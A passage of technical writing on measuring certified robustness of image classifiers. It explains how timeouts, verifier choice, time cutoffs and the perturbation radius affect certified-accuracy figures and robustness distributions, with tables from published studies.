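Leaving out undecided images and reporting the share of decided ones that are robust can favour the network with more timeouts. At 2/255, this share is 70.7 per cent for CNN-7 (6,604 of 9,342) and 70.4 per cent for the wide network (6,028 of 8,567). Excluding the undecided images raises the wide network's figure by 10.1 points and CNN-7's by only 4.7, which shrinks the gap between them from 5.76 points to about 0.3.

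This calculation assumes, without good reason, that undecided images are robust as often as decided ones. If the verifier immediately refutes the misclassified images, the decided images include all of them, while the undecided images are those for which a search has already failed to find counterexamples.

The result can also move in the wrong direction when the verifier gets more time. Here is an invented example with 100 images, where "not robust" includes misclassified images:

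| Cutoff | Proven robust | Not robust | Undecided | Robust share of decided images | Range for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | 50% to 90% |
| 1,000 s | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 60% to 70% |

The longer run proves ten more images robust, yet the robust share of decided images falls by 16 points, so someone could report a higher figure by stopping early. The range of possible robustness narrows from both ends and now excludes the short run's 83 per cent.

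Evaluators can also leave out misclassified images if they say so. The result is the share of the network's correct predictions that are proved robust. For CNN-7 at 2/255, this is 6,604 out of 8,354, or 79.1 per cent. Multiplying it by the standard accuracy gives the share of all images, 66.04 per cent. A network can score well on this measure by classifying only a few easy images correctly, so the standard accuracy needs to be reported with it.

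### Different verifiers and different cutoffs

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. This matters in research on certified training, which aims to make networks easier to prove robust. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) say in *CTBENCH* that researchers often evaluate these methods with different verification methods and training schedules, which makes the results hard to compare.

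A network's certified accuracy can depend heavily on the verifier. One published CIFAR-10 network was trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss based on interval arithmetic with a loss based on attacks. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, its certified accuracy is 51.35 per cent with an incomplete verifier and 63.24 per cent with a complete one. For another MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the figures are 34.64 and 35.44 per cent, so no fixed correction can convert an incomplete verifier's result into a complete one's.

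The choice of verifier can even reverse the ranking of training methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN, an incomplete verifier. The table compares their results at 2/255 with the certified accuracies the methods' developers obtained with complete verifiers. IBP, the oldest of the three methods, uses only interval arithmetic, while SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box inside the permitted set.

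| Training method | Certified by CROWN, retrained | Accuracy under attack, retrained | Certified by a complete verifier, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | – |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 63.24% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 62.84% |

IBP leads when CROWN checks the networks. But no verifier could certify more than 57.50 per cent of the images for the retrained IBP network, because an attack breaks the rest. The original MTL-IBP and SABR networks are both well above that figure. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is real for these networks. Most of the difference between SABR's 46.29 per cent and its original 62.84 per cent probably comes from the verifier, though the comparison would suggest that the retraining had failed.

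The time limit has a similar effect. A longer run can add proofs but can't remove any, at least if the verifier doesn't change its strategy to suit the limit. Certified accuracy can therefore be higher with a 1,000-second limit than with a 100-second one, even for the same network.

A short cutoff may still be enough to rank training methods. Kaulen and colleagues trained networks with many different settings and kept those on the Pareto front, where no other setting did better on standard or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the fronts unchanged. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds.

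These fronts come from networks with the same architecture, so the finding may not extend to networks of different sizes. Kaulen and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with several architectures and a cutoff of 300 seconds, and they warn that the short limit may favour smaller networks. The VNN-COMP results for the pair at 2/255 support this concern, since the wide network timed out more than twice as often as the other, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

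Small differences between published methods also need careful interpretation. The original MTL-IBP and SABR networks differ by 0.40 percentage points of certified accuracy at 2/255, but the smallest timeout rate among the six networks in VNN-COMP was 1.32 per cent. If MTL-IBP and SABR had similar timeout rates, deciding the remaining images could easily reverse their order.

The two bounds apply only to the images tested. Kaulen and colleagues found that choosing training settings on the test images, a common practice in this field, gave better results than choosing them on separate validation images. Choosing settings this way makes the certified accuracy too optimistic as an estimate for new images, although a proof for a test image remains valid.

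### Harder to verify is not less robust

A low certified accuracy can mean that a network has many counterexamples or that its properties are hard to prove. In results from Tjeng and colleagues, a network that was harder to verify was also more robust. At a permitted change of 0.1, the verifier took 136 seconds per image on average for the convolutional network trained on attacks, and left some images undecided. For the fully connected network trained on attacks, it took 3.7 seconds and decided every image. The convolutional network is robust on at least 92.79 per cent of the images, and the fully connected network on exactly 90.26 per cent.

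Size doesn't explain all of this difficulty. The two convolutional networks in their table have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but the one trained on attacks took 39 times as long to verify as the one trained on bounds. On average, the verifier had to consider both cases for 546 ReLUs per image in the attack-trained network, compared with 121 in the other. It could also rule out fewer wrong labels in advance, about three of the nine instead of between six and seven. The attack-trained network's robust accuracy could still be as high as 95.79 per cent, slightly above the other network's 95.62.

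Adversarial training can make a network both more robust and slower to verify. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, trained a small digit classifier in the ordinary way and with two kinds of adversarial training. Both adversarial methods made the network more robust, but one multiplied the number of timeouts by 69 and the other by 59. An evaluator who took timeouts as a sign of weakness would have wrongly concluded that adversarial training made the network less robust.

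For some users, a network that is hard to verify is faulty for that reason alone. A certification authority that needs a proof for every input cannot use robustness that nobody can prove. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research on certified training should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Certified accuracy is the right measure for these users, as long as the evaluator describes it correctly. An accurate description would be that α,β-CROWN proved 60.28 per cent of the images robust within 1,000 seconds each and left 14.33 per cent undecided, not that the network is robust on 60.28 per cent of the images.

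### The largest safe change for each input

All these percentages depend on the permitted change ε, and a different ε may reverse the ranking of two networks. Bosman and colleagues give an example with training images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100 per cent of its correctly classified images and another on 93 per cent. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49 per cent and the second on 66 per cent.

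They therefore estimate a critical ε for each image, the largest change for which the network provably keeps the right label. These values over many images form the network's robustness distribution. For the digit networks, they tested 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, with a one-hour time limit per query.

A binary search avoids testing every value of ε, because a proof at one ε also holds for every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε is also a counterexample at every larger one. So if the query at 0.005 times out but the verifier proves the property at 0.007, the image is also safe at 0.005. On 12 digit networks, the search needed about 12 queries per training image when it ran two at a time, and took almost two hours.

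Undecided queries matter when they fall between the largest proven value and the smallest value with a counterexample. Suppose the search for one image ends like this:

| ε | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | safe | safe | timeout | timeout | unsafe |

Bosman and colleagues record 0.003, the last proven value, as a conservative lower bound and 0.009 as an upper bound. They call the difference of 0.006 the verification gap. Without the timeouts, the gap would be 0.002, the distance between neighbouring values.

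Plotting both values for all images gives two curves. For any ε, one shows the share of images proven safe at that size or larger, and the other shows the share with no known counterexample up to that size. Robust accuracy on correctly classified images lies between the two curves. To compare two networks by the share of all test images, the evaluator has to multiply each curve by the network's standard accuracy.

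For the 12 ordinary digit networks, timeouts and other failures widened the gap in only 61 of 2,301 cases, or 2.7 per cent. They were much more common for adversarially trained networks and harder images:

| Network | Training | Images with a widened gap | Images with no query solved | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small digit network | ordinary | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| small digit network | adversarial (PGD) | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 |
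| large traffic-sign network | ordinary | 62.9% | 0% | 0.010 |
| large traffic-sign network | adversarial (PGD) | 84.6% | 0% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network | ordinary | 12.2% | 18.9% | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 residual network | adversarial (FGSM) | 3.3% | 59.5% | 0.027 |

The last row shows why images with no solved query need their own column. A widened gap is rarer in that row than in any other, but only because the verifier solved no queries for most of the images. The average gap also excludes those images. The evaluator knows only that their critical ε is at least zero, and dropping them would repeat the mistake of removing undecided inputs from the denominator.

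Bosman and colleagues excluded their CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis because of these failures. They chose not to add images selected for being easy to verify, since this would have biased the distributions.

To judge whether the gaps matter, they tested whether the distributions of lower and upper bounds differ significantly. The two distributions differed for most of the fully connected traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 networks, so the true shape of the distribution is uncertain. The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, but the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that its distribution is reliable. The network had a test accuracy of 36.7 per cent, the experiment used 100 test images, and the verifier solved no query for 51 per cent of the images the network classified correctly. With fewer than 20 images left, the test could have missed a large difference.
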